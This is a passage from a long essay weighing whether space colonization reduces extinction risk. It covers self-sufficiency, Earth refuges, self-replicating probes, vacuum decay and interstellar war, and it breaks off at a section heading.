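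So the first crew could not have survived even a two-year disaster without outside help. The result may understate how well simpler designs would work, because a shelter or a Mars base would not need a rainforest, and engineers now know about the soil problem. A single trial can't establish a failure rate. But capable designers did not foresee either problem, and a colony would have to solve its own unforeseen problems with whatever it had on hand.

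Biosphere 2 also avoided much of the difficulty a colony would face. Its chief engineer, William Dempster, told Nick D and Rob S that supplying energy and all the outside conditions independently would make the task "orders of magnitude more challenging".

### Lankhof's trade-off

Settlers could avoid many of these problems by trading with Earth, but they would then depend on Earth's survival. Lankhof describes this as a trade-off between a settlement's economic viability and its existential security. A settlement that specializes in what it does best and buys everything else will be richer, but it may die after a catastrophe elsewhere. Making everything itself would require many small, inefficient industries, and the settlement may then fail for lack of money or willing settlers.

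The simple model of independent failures roughly shows how much dependence on outside supplies adds to the risk. Suppose that Earth and Mars each have a 10 percent chance per century of destroying themselves, and that a settlement also dies if it loses essential supplies.

| How the two depend on each other | Chance per century of losing both |
|---|---|
| Neither needs the other | 1% |
| Mars needs Earth, but has an even chance of adapting if supplies stop | 5.5% |
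| Mars cannot survive without Earth | 10% |
| Neither can survive without the other | 19% |

A Mars colony that cannot survive without Earth gives no protection against losing Earth, since the risk of losing both is the same 10 percent as for Earth alone. If each planet depends on the other, the risk is higher than with one planet, because the failure of either would destroy both. The colony could reduce this danger by trading with Earth in ordinary times while paying every year to maintain stocks and workshops that it hardly uses.

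Lankhof expects curiosity, adventure, pride, profit and national rivalry to drive settlement, and protection from extinction to count for little. If so, builders have little reason to pay for that idle capacity. Lankhof therefore wants people who care about extinction to influence the plans early.

### Gottlieb's case for colonies, and why few would pay for them

Gottlieb makes a form of the argument from distance, claiming that colonies would make separate pockets of humanity "catastrophe independent". He calls two pockets independent if a catastrophe in one does not necessarily cause a catastrophe in the other. Even a spill-over probability q of 90 percent would meet this definition, while giving hardly any protection. His conclusion requires a q much closer to zero, which he does not try to establish. Like Ord, he grants that some risks are correlated but thinks that colonies would remove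 the rest.

His explanation of why democracies underinvest in colonies is more original. It starts with discounting, the habit of giving future benefits less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a person's well-being a hundred years from now counts for 0.76 percent as much as the same well-being today. A self-sufficient colony would take at least a century to build, so almost all of its benefits would count for very little.

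People seem to discount future lives, but the amount depends on how researchers ask. In one survey that Gottlieb cites, respondents would give up 45 lives in a hundred years to save one now, and another found ratios as high as 243 to 1. When Shane Frederick asked people to name their own figure instead of choosing between two programs, the median was 3.2 to 1. Over a century, these ratios correspond to yearly discount rates of about 4, 6 and 1 percent.

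People also give little extra weight to extinction itself. In a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, participants compared peace, a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Of those who ranked the three in that order, from best to worst, only about 23.5 percent saw the step from 99 percent to everyone, which a colony is meant to prevent, as the greater loss.

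The other obstacle Gottlieb identifies is buck-passing. A country that builds a colony pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to people in other countries and people not yet born. Each generation therefore has a reason to leave the work to the next, and future generations cannot object.

He doubts that profitable side businesses would help, because they rarely need a colony. For example, a company could mine helium-3, a possible fusion fuel, with a small outpost on the Moon. He thinks rivalry with the Soviet Union drove the Apollo program, so it doesn't reassure him either. By 1972, when the landings ended, over 60 percent of Americans in one survey thought the country was spending too much on space.

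Gottlieb concludes that self-sufficient colonies are most likely to be built in unattractive circumstances. A government might build one in a panic after spotting an asteroid, or a totalitarian regime might do so to make its rule permanent. To avoid this, he favors advisory assemblies, or even legislative chambers, that represent future generations.

### Moon and Mars plans in late 2026

Gottlieb's account largely leaves out private companies, yet much of the current hope rests on Elon Musk's SpaceX. In February 2026 Musk shifted SpaceX's focus from Mars to building a city on the Moon, which he said might take less than 10 years, compared with more than 20 for Mars. In December he hoped to land the company's Starship rocket on the Moon in late 2028 and on Mars, without a crew, in five or six years, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть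 лет* (2026).

Starship has reached orbit but must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly full Moon or Mars missions, Jones reported in October 2026 in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*. *The dark side of Starship's success* (Doménech, 2026) reports that SpaceX is focusing on using it to expand the Starlink satellite network and put AI data centers in orbit. This fits Gottlieb's view that commercial interests in space do not require colonies, but it is weak evidence because it reflects only one company's priorities.

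The American government's plans are also at an early stage. NASA (2026) intends to send four astronauts into low Earth orbit in 2027 to test systems for later landings. It hopes to land people on the Moon in 2028, but it will choose between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin only after tests, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). The longest human stay on another world is still the three days two Apollo astronauts spent on the Moon in 1972.

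The Moon is a better base than Mars for resettling Earth, since it is only days away and its weaker gravity makes launches easier, but it is a worse place to become self-sufficient. Salotti pointed out that lunar nights last about 14 days, so settlers might need artificial light for crops and much more energy. He thought 110 people might be too few there.

### Refuges on Earth

A refuge on Earth could be a bunker, a remote island or a submarine, and the people inside would not need a spaceship to resettle the planet. After a pandemic, as Nick D and Rob S note, they could collect machines and perhaps food from the empty cities, if they sterilized them carefully. After a nuclear war or an asteroid strike, the surface might be nearly as hostile as another planet, and a shelter would have to do almost everything a Mars colony does.

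An inhabited island has soil, air and some industry, but it shares its atmosphere with the rest of the world. A nuclear submarine can make its own air and fresh water, but its crew usually runs out of food within months. A bunker can hold years of supplies if somebody pays to keep it stocked.

Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra compared such refuges with colonies in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015). In a passage that Gottlieb quotes, they judged that for someone who only wants to reduce the risk of global catastrophe, "extraterrestrial refuges are unlikely to be advantageous". Their main reason was cost. Gottlieb replied that launch prices are falling, and that it is unclear whether refuges on Earth protect better than colonies against any threat.

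Nick D and Rob S made a rough comparison of the costs of a sealed building and a Martian colony. A sealed building the size of the Pentagon could house 4,000 families for about $1 billion, excluding equipment for food and energy. Musk had estimated $100 billion to $10 trillion for a Martian city of a million. They scaled this down to 16,000 people and got $1.6 billion to $160 billion for transport alone. The true gap is probably wider, because a colony with a sixtieth of the people would still need most of the same industries.

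The strongest reply in favor of space settlements is that space forces people to stay isolated. One of Lankhof's readers imagined a network of expensive bunkers where a sleepy resident orders a pizza or leaves a vent open, and nobody notices until a pandemic gets in. A serious mistake in a space colony would probably kill people quickly, so the survivors would learn from it.

This argument is persuasive about air, which cannot drift from Earth to Mars, but less so about visitors and cargo. A colony that depends on regular supply ships could let in an infection, much as Western Samoa did in 1918, and would need the same kind of guarded border as a bunker. People in a bunker can also practice by sealing the doors for a year, seeing what fails and then leaving safely.

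The philosopher Ian Stoner doubted that humanity would need a colony to survive even an asteroid strike, and joked that the dinosaurs died out because they lacked blankets. Gottlieb answered in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* that the real alternative to a space program is a massive series of bunkers with supplies for thousands of years. That seems to overstate the supplies needed, since the dark and cold after an impact would last years or perhaps decades.

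Colonies may have one political advantage over shelters. Nick D and Rob S observed that a government could easily close a shelter when money ran short, but would have to spend billions to bring colonists home. Until the colonists could support themselves, however, their lives would depend on the government continuing to pay.

### Settlements run by machines

A settlement of AI systems and robots would need no farms, breathable air, medicine or schools. Low gravity would not affect its reproduction, and it could restore lost members from stored copies, so the estimates based on inbreeding would not apply. It would also avoid most of the social work, such as raising babies and caring for the sick, that makes up half of all work in Salotti's model of a 110-person settlement.

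A machine settlement would need electronics more urgently than a human colony, which could do more by hand if it ran short of robots. A machine settlement that could not make chips would lose its workers along with its tools, within a few decades at most if Salotti's ten-year lifetime is right. The AI data centers that SpaceX plans to put in orbit would have this problem. They would be physically separate from the computers on the ground but would depend on launches from Earth for every replacement.

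One of SpaceX's founding team members expects robots to build settlements before any humans arrive (Zimmerman 2026, *Elon Musk’s plans to colonize space launches this year*). If the robots could also mine, smelt and make chips without help, a colony would need far fewer people and might become self-sufficient much sooner than Gottlieb's hundred years. But robots that could also rebuild themselves, which would do the most to make settlements self-sufficient, would be self-replicating machines, one of the hazards said to cross any distance.

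## Self-replicating machines, vacuum decay and other hazards that spread through space

Robots that build copies of themselves from local rock might keep spreading until they reached every other settlement. Most disasters can't spread this way because they use up their energy close to where they start, so distance protects everyone else.

Stone sorted hazards by the size of civilization they could destroy. The table regroups the main ones by what happens to them as they travel.

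| As the hazard travels | Examples | Who is out of range |
|---|---|---|
| It stays on one planet | Supervolcanoes, nuclear winter, asteroid impacts, a runaway greenhouse effect | Anyone on another world |
| It weakens with distance | Stellar superflares, supernovae, quasars | Settlements around other stars, or far across the galaxy for the largest events |
| It renews itself from what it reaches | Self-replicating machines, vacuum decay, perhaps strange matter | Possibly nobody |

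Soot from a nuclear war stays in the planet's atmosphere. Radiation from a supernova crosses space, but it spreads out as it travels, so at ten times the distance it is a hundred times weaker. Astronomers usually estimate that a supernova would have to be within a few tens of light-years to badly damage Earth's ozone layer. Roughly 450 stars lie within 30 light-years of the Sun, out of a hundred billion or more in the galaxy.

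A self-propagating hazard doesn't fade with distance, because it takes new material or energy from each place it reaches. Distance delays it, but the spill-over probability q could still be close to one. Germs also copy themselves, but they need a host or a ship to cross space, so quarantine can work against them.

### Doubling and heat

Self-replicating machines are dangerous because their number keeps doubling. Suppose a machine weighing a trillionth of a gram copies itself every hour, and every copy does the same. After 50 hours the machines weigh about a kilogram, and probably nobody has noticed them. After 100 hours they weigh about 10^15 kilograms, roughly the dry mass of all life on Earth.

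In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas explained why machines could not consume the biosphere that fast. He assumed that they would use about 100 megajoules of energy, and give it off as heat, for each kilogram of living matter they converted. In the example above, they would convert half the biosphere in the last hour. That would release heat more than a hundred times faster than Earth absorbs sunlight, overheating the machines along with everything else.

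Freitas calculated that machines slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to finish. A rough check supports him. The heat would average about 4 watts per square meter over Earth's surface during those 20 months, close to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Faster machines would release heat more quickly and be detectable sooner. Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could catch every case he examined early enough for defenders to respond.

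His limit applies to machines that share one atmosphere. Machines on an asteroid could radiate their heat into space and would have plenty of sunlight. At Earth's distance from the Sun, one square meter of solar panel with 20 percent efficiency produces 100 megajoules in a little over four days. If energy were the only limit, lightweight machines could therefore double in number within weeks, but mining and chip-making would probably slow them down much more. Their waste heat would still be detectable as infrared light, but only to someone looking in the right direction.

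### How fast probes could cross a galaxy

If each self-replicating probe builds two more, 37 generations are enough to produce one for every star in a galaxy of 100 billion. Crossing the galaxy takes much longer. If a probe flies to a star 10 light-years away at a tenth of the speed of light, the trip takes 100 years. If it then spends 400 years building copies, the probes advance 10 light-years every 500 years and cross the Milky Way's 100,000 light-years in 5 million years. Edge's *The Longevity Factor* gives a similar figure of ten million years. Both times are very long by human standards but less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

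In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg describe a much faster method, which begins with taking Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. About six hours of the Sun's full output would then be enough to launch probes directly at every reachable galaxy. At half the speed of light, probes could reach more than a hundred million galaxies, and one could cross the Milky Way in 200,000 years.

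Their study examined what the laws of physics would allow under optimistic assumptions about engineering, and nobody has built anything like these probes. But it suggests that a single settlement controlling the energy of one star could send machines in every direction at once. If it did, the width of the settled region would not protect anyone for long.

### Whether one release is enough

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross argued in a 2015 blog post, which Stone quotes, that one civilization could ruin a galaxy by maliciously releasing a single self-replicating probe. The probe would copy itself, build immensely powerful lasers and fire at any planet that showed signs of technology. The galaxy would then stay empty of spacefaring civilizations until its stars burned out.

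In a comment on Stone's essay, Lukas Finnveden replied that Stross's scenario is about killing civilizations before they have advanced technology, and that an advanced one could probably watch for hostile machines and destroy them before they grew too strong. Another reader, Ben Smith, thought that anyone able to build such machines could also build defences against them. Stone disagreed and could not imagine a defence against a probe that studies its target's defences and redesigns itself. Neither side offered calculations, and the answer depends partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space.

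Early detection would be hard if the machines started in an uninhabited star system, a common situation. Suppose they double once a year, and the nearest settlement is ten light-years away. Its telescopes show the system as it was ten years ago, and ships at half the speed of light take another 20 years to arrive. In those 30 years the machines could multiply a billionfold, from an installation of a thousand tonnes to the mass of an asteroid 10 kilometers across. A guard already in the system could respond within months, before the machines had more than doubled. Finnveden's reply therefore works best if somebody watches the empty systems as well as the settled ones.

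Even if well-defended settlements survived, hostile machines might still destroy young colonies, which would resemble the undeveloped civilizations in Stross's argument. In Ord's model, survivors resettle the places that fail. If the machines destroyed new colonies, survivors could no longer do this, and the number of settlements would shrink with every local catastrophe.

Other machines might keep the hostile ones in check. In 2019 the astronomer Duncan Forgan simulated probes that prey on other probes as they move through a network of stars. He wanted to know whether predators could explain why nobody has seen any alien probes. He used the standard equations for predators and prey. In their simplest form, with x prey and y predators, they are

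change in prey = ax − bxy

change in predators = cxy − dy.

Prey multiply at rate a and die when they meet predators. Each predator reproduces at a rate of c times the number of prey, and predators die off at rate d. The two populations balance when there are d/c prey. This number is above zero because predators that ate all the prey would starve.

Forgan found many stable outcomes in which large numbers of prey probes survived across the galaxy, usually outnumbering the predators. If the prey are the hostile machines, this suggests that releasing predators might not wipe them out. The prey in Huffaker's maze of oranges survived in much the same way, by moving on before the predators arrived. But Forgan's equations assume that predators need prey to survive, whereas settlements could keep building guard machines in their own factories after hostile ones became rare, and could perhaps hunt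 down the last of them.

The galaxy's history provides some weak evidence about the danger from hostile probes. The galaxy is over 13 billion years old, long enough for probes to have crossed it many times, yet nobody has found signs of any. Perhaps they are rarely released, or they fail. But if no other technological civilization has ever arisen nearby, the absence of probes is not evidence about the danger.

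### Strange matter

Ordinary atomic nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. Some physicists have proposed that matter with a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. If so, a small lump of it, called a strangelet, might convert any ordinary matter it touched. Stone imagines a converted planet throwing out strangelets that convert other planets.

Strange matter could spread from one world to another only if two further conditions held. First, a strangelet would probably have to be neutral or negatively charged to start a runaway conversion, because a positive one would repel atomic nuclei, which are also positive. Physicists who reviewed the danger for an American collider in 2000 thought a stable negative strangelet unlikely. Second, a converted planet would have to scatter strangelets, not just heat and ordinary debris.

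### A vacuum that might decay

Vacuum decay would travel much faster than any of these. In modern physics, fields fill all of space, and the vacuum is the state in which they hold as little energy as possible. The fields may be able to settle in more than one way, just as a ball can rest in a hollow on a hillside while a deeper valley lies beyond the next ridge. A vacuum is metastable if, like the hollow, it is stable against small disturbances but a lower-energy state lies beyond a barrier.

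The change would start as a tiny bubble of the lower-energy vacuum. Making the bubble's wall costs energy, and filling its inside with the new vacuum releases energy. If the wall costs σ per unit of area and the new vacuum releases ΔV per unit of volume, a bubble of radius R has the energy

E = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ΔV.

Small bubbles of lower-energy vacuum collapse because growth would add more energy to the wall than it would release from the interior. Beyond a radius of 2σ/ΔV, where σ is the wall's energy per unit area and ΔV is the difference in energy density between the two vacuums, growth lowers the total energy, so the bubble expands on its own. The energy it releases accelerates the wall to nearly the speed of light. *Destroying the universe*, a 2026 forum essay, points out that there would be almost no warning, because the wall would arrive just behind the radiation it gave off.

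*Vacuum Decay*, an online summary of an expert survey, compares the process to a bomb because it releases far more energy than it takes to start. Its fuel is space itself, though, so it would never run out. The laws of chemistry would not hold inside the bubble. The physicists Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia, who called vacuum decay "the ultimate ecological catastrophe", calculated in 1980 that the interior would probably collapse under its own gravity, so no new form of life could develop there either.

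Physicists take vacuum decay seriously because of the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. They can use the Standard Model, the best current theory of particles and their forces, to predict the field's energy at strengths far beyond anything measured. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) reports that this energy seems to peak at a field strength of about 10^10 GeV and then fall below its present value. (A GeV is roughly the energy contained in a proton's mass.) The field's strength is now 246 GeV, so it would be at a low point in energy, with a lower one far beyond the peak.

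The prediction depends heavily on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. Physicists define that mass in several ways, and *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (Baer and Barger, 2026) explains that the vacuum comes out stable or metastable depending on which value they use. A future electron-positron collider could measure the mass to within a few hundredths of a GeV. That would largely settle what the Standard Model predicts, but unknown particles or forces could still make the vacuum stable.

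### How long the vacuum should last

If the Standard Model is right and the vacuum is metastable, it should still last far longer than the universe has existed. *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues, 2024) estimates a rate of 10^-871 bubbles per billion years in a cube about 3.3 billion light-years on each side. The chance of a bubble forming in a region as large as the observable universe, over a period as long as its age, would be about 10^-866.

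The exponent is uncertain by hundreds because small errors in the measured masses and forces change it greatly. If the Higgs mass, the top mass and the strength of the strong nuclear force all differed from their best estimates by one standard error in the direction that makes decay more likely, the rate would rise to about 10^-452, which is still negligible.

An earlier paper, *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* (Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz, 2017), calculated that the vacuum has a lifetime of 10^161 years, and more than 10^65 years with 95 percent confidence. A later version lowered these figures to 10^139 and 10^58 years. The universe is 13.8 billion (about 10^10) years old. Edge puts the chance of a bubble at perhaps less than one in ten billion per year. That bound is roughly the limit the universe's age suggests, and is far higher than the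 chance implied by the calculated lifetimes.

Spontaneous decay therefore gives little reason to worry about settlements, and spreading out would not change its rate. The calculations do not cover bubbles that somebody makes.

### What cosmic rays rule out

People have worried for decades that a particle collider could start vacuum decay. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider in court, describes the response from CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider. CERN argued that more violent collisions already happen in nature, because cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the atmosphere. If collisions like those in the collider could trigger a disaster, cosmic rays would have done so long ago. CERN used the same reasoning about strangelets.

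A collision between the most energetic cosmic ray on record and a proton would have had about 50 times the energy of a collision in the Large Hadron Collider, so the next few generations of colliders should also be safe.

Our survival is weaker evidence that vacuum decay is rare than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe it if it had happened. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom addressed this problem by using the date of Earth's formation. If natural disasters of this kind were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached them, but Earth formed fairly late. They inferred with 99.9 percent confidence that such disasters strike any given place less than once in a billion years. Colliders on Earth add only a tiny number of collisions to those in nature, so their share of the risk is far smaller.

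The argument protects against collisions that nature has already tried. It doesn't cover arrangements of particles that never occur without an engineer.

### Possible in principle, or possible to trigger

Strumia estimated that triggering vacuum decay would take only about 500 joules, enough to lift a 50-kilogram weight one meter. But that energy would have to take the form of about a thousand Higgs particles that overlap in a region far smaller than an atomic nucleus and act together as a single wave. Collisions between only a few particles, however energetic, almost never produce this state, and the probability is about as small as for spontaneous decay. Strumia argued that violent objects in space may have produced up to 10^60 times more high-energy collisions than physicists had usually assumed, and that even this many could not have triggered decay.

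Strumia then asked whether someone could create the state deliberately. One scheme would focus a thousand or more Higgs particles on a single point. But the particles decay almost immediately, and making enough of them would require far more than a thousand colliders, each running at energies far beyond those of any existing machine.

A 2026 update to the paper describes another scheme, in which streams of electrons converge from all sides and strengthen the Higgs field where they meet. In one simulation, a strong enough stream created a growing bubble, while one about 10 percent weaker did not. The stronger stream used about 20 million electrons with a total energy of about 160 megajoules, roughly what an electric car's battery holds. But each electron needed about seven million times the energy of a proton in the Large Hadron Collider. Strumia chose favorable conditions and warned that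 modest errors in the approximations could change the outcome.

This seems to me the most worrying of the recent physics results, because it identifies a possible method whose main obstacle is the extreme engineering required. But it is only a rough simulation of machines that nobody knows how to build.

Strumia considered that somebody might create a bubble to extract energy from the vacuum, which could store it about 10^37 times more densely than nuclear fuel. In theory, intense beams pressing on a small bubble might hold it back while its makers extracted the energy, but Strumia noted that controlling it would involve dangerously short timescales. People seeking energy could therefore cause a disaster without intending to.

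Tiny black holes might also trigger vacuum decay, since they are extremely hot and could supply the energy for a bubble. Some physicists calculated that they would do so easily, but more recent work suggests otherwise. Geller and Telem (2026), in *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay*, studied bubbles forming around small black holes in two simplified models. They found that fast-moving bubble walls quickly radiate their energy away, so decay always remains exponentially unlikely, though they did not rule out other ways for bubbles to form. *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse* (2025) also found only a weak effect. According to *Destroying the universe*, making such a black hole with present methods would take an accelerator nearly as long as the Milky Way's radius.

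### What physicists guess

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, surveyed physicists on whether the vacuum is metastable and whether its decay could be triggered artificially. They contacted 105 and got 20 replies. On average, respondents put the chance that the vacuum is metastable at 45.6 percent, but seven gave at most 10 percent, seven gave 70 to 95 percent, and six chose 50 percent, often to say that nobody can know.

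The respondents then estimated the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger decay if the vacuum is metastable. The paper reports an average of 18.8 percent, with eleven people answering zero. That average conflicts with the paper's breakdown of the answers. Five people gave at least 90 percent, one gave 50 and one gave 10, so the average would be at least 25.5 percent even if everyone else said zero. Either way, few respondents gave an answer near the average.

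Four of those who answered zero thought that if triggering vacuum decay were possible, it would already have happened in the hot early universe or in some natural event since. Those who gave the highest answers thought that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow. Strumia's work weakens both arguments. A thousand Higgs particles may never have come together naturally in the required wave, so the absence of natural decay is little evidence that engineers couldn't trigger it. But even an advanced civilization may be unable to produce a state that the laws of physics allow, because there may be no available process that leads to it.

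*Destroying the universe* gives a more detailed personal estimate, with about a 90 percent chance that we live in a false (metastable) vacuum and about a 25 percent chance that an advanced civilization could deliberately trigger its decay. Most of the 25 percent comes from instabilities in a future theory of quantum gravity, about which almost nobody can say anything definite. The Higgs field contributes about 10 percent. The essay does not cover Strumia's electron streams.

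### Stone's table and the replies

The probabilities in the next table are Stone's personal judgments from 2025. The last column lists doubts, some from readers and some from Stone's text.

| Hazard | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilization | Doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | Finnveden and Smith: defenders could destroy them |
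| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | Stone: an advanced civilization could probably contain it |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | Finnveden: it may be impossible to trigger |
| Decay of protons or other particles | 10% | 100% | Stone: probably local, unless it can spread |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | A reader, Sharmake: physics may allow only consistent histories |
| Changes to the constants of physics | 10% | 100% | Sharmake: depends on shaky physics |
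| Collisions with other universes | 10% | 100% | None specific |

Stone is more cautious in parts of the text than in the table. The text describes strange matter as a probably solvable problem, but the table gives it an 80 percent chance of ending a galactic civilization. In a footnote, Stone adds that a conservative figure for the speculative physics would be closer to 1 percent than to 10 percent.

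Finnveden's main objection was that the 50 percent for vacuum decay came from the survey question about whether decay is possible at all. Respondents gave much lower odds that anyone could trigger it. Stone answered that advanced enough technology can achieve anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden's counterexample was a black hole of 10^100 kilograms. Physicists can describe exactly how it would behave, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of matter. I find the counterexample convincing, though it doesn't show that triggering vacuum decay is also out of reach.

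The total risk depends heavily on these choices. If the hazards are independent, Stone's guesses for the last six in the table give a 71 percent chance that at least one is real and fatal. Multiplying the survey's two averages gives vacuum decay about a 10 percent chance of being both possible and triggerable. With that figure and Stone's conservative 1 percent for each of the other five, the total falls to about 14 percent.

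That is still a large chance of losing everything, and the list may be incomplete. Stone grouped 100 cosmic threats by the decade of their discovery and thought the rate of discovery might already have peaked. But Stone also assumed that the list covers less than half of the threats that exist, and compared guessing the rest to asking an ancient Roman about the dangers of AI. The essay's title says that interstellar travel will "probably" doom the long-term future. When asked about the word, Stone said it meant just over 50 percent.

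### Regions that expansion carries out of reach

A vacuum decay bubble moving at almost the speed of light can't reach every part of the universe, because the expansion of space is speeding up. Distant galaxies will eventually recede so fast that light from one can never reach another. The boundary beyond which signals sent now will never arrive is called a cosmic horizon, and no hazard limited to the speed of light could cross it.

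Edge describes a proposal by the physicist Ashoke Sen to use the expansion of the universe to protect against vacuum decay. A civilization would split into groups and send them far enough apart for the expansion to separate them. Galaxies about 5 million light-years apart would be far enough if gravity doesn't hold them together. Each group would have to keep dividing, because a bubble of decayed vacuum would eventually form inside any one horizon.

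The separation takes a very long time. In a simplified model of the future expansion, distances between such galaxies multiply by about 2.7 every 17.5 billion years, and light can never cross a gap wider than about 17.5 billion light-years. A galaxy now at distance d then passes out of reach after about

t = 17.5 billion years × ln(17.5 billion light-years / d).

| Distance now | Time until it is out of reach |
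|---|---|
| 5 million light-years | about 143 billion years |
| 50 million light-years | about 103 billion years |
| 1 billion light-years | about 50 billion years |

This agrees with Jelle Donders, who wrote in a reply to Stone's essay that our local group of galaxies will be isolated in 100 to 150 billion years. The horizon protects only against disasters that start after the separation, because a vacuum decay bubble that formed earlier could still be travelling towards us.

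Fast travel would put probes out of contact sooner, but not immediately. Two probes that leave in opposite directions at 0.7 times the speed of light move apart at about 0.94 times the speed of light, so a signal from one can still reach the other. Dan Keys pointed out that the two speeds don't simply add, correcting Donders's initial view that probes leaving at nearly the speed of light would be out of each other's reach immediately. If the probes coast, the simplified model above puts them out of contact after roughly 8 billion years.

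*Destroying the universe* models settlers spreading through the universe while some of the galaxies they settle trigger vacuum decay. Even if the settlers expanded at the speed of light, only about 12 percent of the galaxies would survive an average of 100 triggers within the horizon, and about 1.2 percent would survive 1,000. The survivors would be at the outer edge, where bubbles of decay that started behind them could never catch up. Slower settlers would do far worse. If each galaxy triggered decay a million years after it was settled, the settlers would have to expand at more than 99.99 percent of the speed of light to stay ahead.

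The expansion of space doesn't protect settlements in the same galaxy from each other. Gravity holds the Milky Way, Andromeda and the smaller galaxies nearby together, so expansion will never pull them apart. Settlements around the Milky Way's stars will always be within reach of any vacuum decay bubble that one of them creates.

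## Analyses of attack and defence across space

Vacuum decay and runaway machines would reach other settlements without anyone aiming them, but settlements might also attack one another. Spreading out protects people from another settlement only if that settlement can't find them, can't hit them, or doesn't want to attack them.

### The case that expansion breeds war

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in his 2020 book *Dark Skies* that settling space would make human extinction more likely. According to Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, he wants more space science, more satellites to monitor arms and environmental agreements, and protection against asteroids. But he objects to colonies, mining and large structures in space, and thinks humanity should put them off for at least several centuries.

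His reasons are political. In his view, new territory and more powerful machines are safe only if the institutions that restrain people grow along with them. States have not managed to give up war on Earth, where they depend on one another and a large war would be close to suicidal. Deudney doubts that they would do better scattered across the solar system. He expects any Mars colony to turn on Earth eventually, in a war that could threaten civilization, according to Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*

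According to Roy's 2020 review of *Dark Skies*, a sealed habitat could easily become a tiny totalitarian state, because it is so fragile that its government would need to find and remove unstable residents. Such states might fight one another as the Greek city-states did, with far deadlier weapons. Agreements between them would be hard to enforce, because a single remote settlement could ignore a ban that all the others respected.

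The philosopher Phil Torres extended the argument to other stars in a 2018 paper inspired by Deudney's then-unpublished book. Torres summarized the paper in the Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018). Settlers on different worlds would grow apart biologically, slowly through natural selection and much faster by modifying their own bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and politics would diverge too, until they could hardly guess one another's intentions. Some might doubt that the others were conscious, and so feel no duty to spare them.

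Mistrust would then create what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. One side arms to protect itself, the other takes this as preparation for an attack and arms as well, and war becomes more likely even if both want peace. Within a country, a government prevents this by holding a monopoly on force. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes called such a power a Leviathan. Torres thinks distance rules out a Leviathan between the stars. A ship at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach a planet 20 light-years away, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to come back.

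Torres expects deterrence to fail as well. With so many neighbours, a victim might not know which had fired, so it couldn't credibly threaten to retaliate. Anyone who feared a neighbour's weapons would have a reason to strike first. The number of pairs of possible enemies also grows faster than the number of settlements, since six settlements make 15 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Ord's model counts dangers per settlement, so it would understate a danger that grows with the number of pairs.

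People who favor colonization share some of this worry. In *Risks of space colonization*, Kovic (2021) calls colonization humanity's best bet for long-term survival but lists conflict as one of its three main kinds of risk.

In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), John Danaher reconstructs Torres's argument and points out that it shows only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. He expects isolation to reduce conflict, because colonies that share no resources and seldom communicate have little to fight over, and he sees little reason to care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing.

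Hobbes named three motives for violence: competition, fear and the wish for a fearsome reputation. Danaher's reply deals well with competition but not with fear, because people have a reason to care about distant neighbours who could destroy them without warning. Torres's argument therefore depends heavily on how well distance protects a settlement that somebody has decided to attack.

### Ćirković's reply to Torres

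The astronomer Milan Ćirković thought Torres's paper was the best argument against colonization but still found it unpersuasive. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković (2018) argued first that aggression is a product of natural selection, which beings able to copy and redesign themselves would leave behind. This is the weakest part of his reply, because two settlements without any inherited aggression could still fight over conflicting goals or because each fears the other's weapons. Ćirković grants that such motives exist but says Torres has to show that they matter most.

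His points about logistics are stronger. An army sent to another star would arrive after a long delay, far from its supplies, and face defenders who could quickly concentrate their forces. Defenders who were losing could destroy whatever the invaders had come to take. Robbery would also make little sense, because at least a billion stars would remain undefended even if settlers had claimed 99 percent of the stars in the galaxy. People who wanted to spread a religion or ideology could broadcast it using far fewer resources than an invasion would require. However, an attacker that only wanted to kill its neighbour would not need to send an army.

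Ćirković also dismissed weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Pulling apart the Milky Way's stars would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, more than converting 3,000 stars like the Sun entirely into energy would release. It would also take tens of millions of years, giving the victims plenty of time to respond.

He accused Torres of treating very different distances alike. Delays of minutes or hours within the solar system are trivial, he wrote, and delays of years between nearby stars are comparable to those in ancient empires. Only delays of thousands of years or more would have some of the effects Torres describes. This is a good answer to the claim that no common government is possible, but it does little to ease concerns about war, because planets close enough to govern together are also close enough to attack one another.

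Ćirković put the defenders' advantage in interstellar conflict at several orders of magnitude. He gave no calculation and noted that nobody had made a serious strategic study of the subject.

### Millidge's war between galaxies

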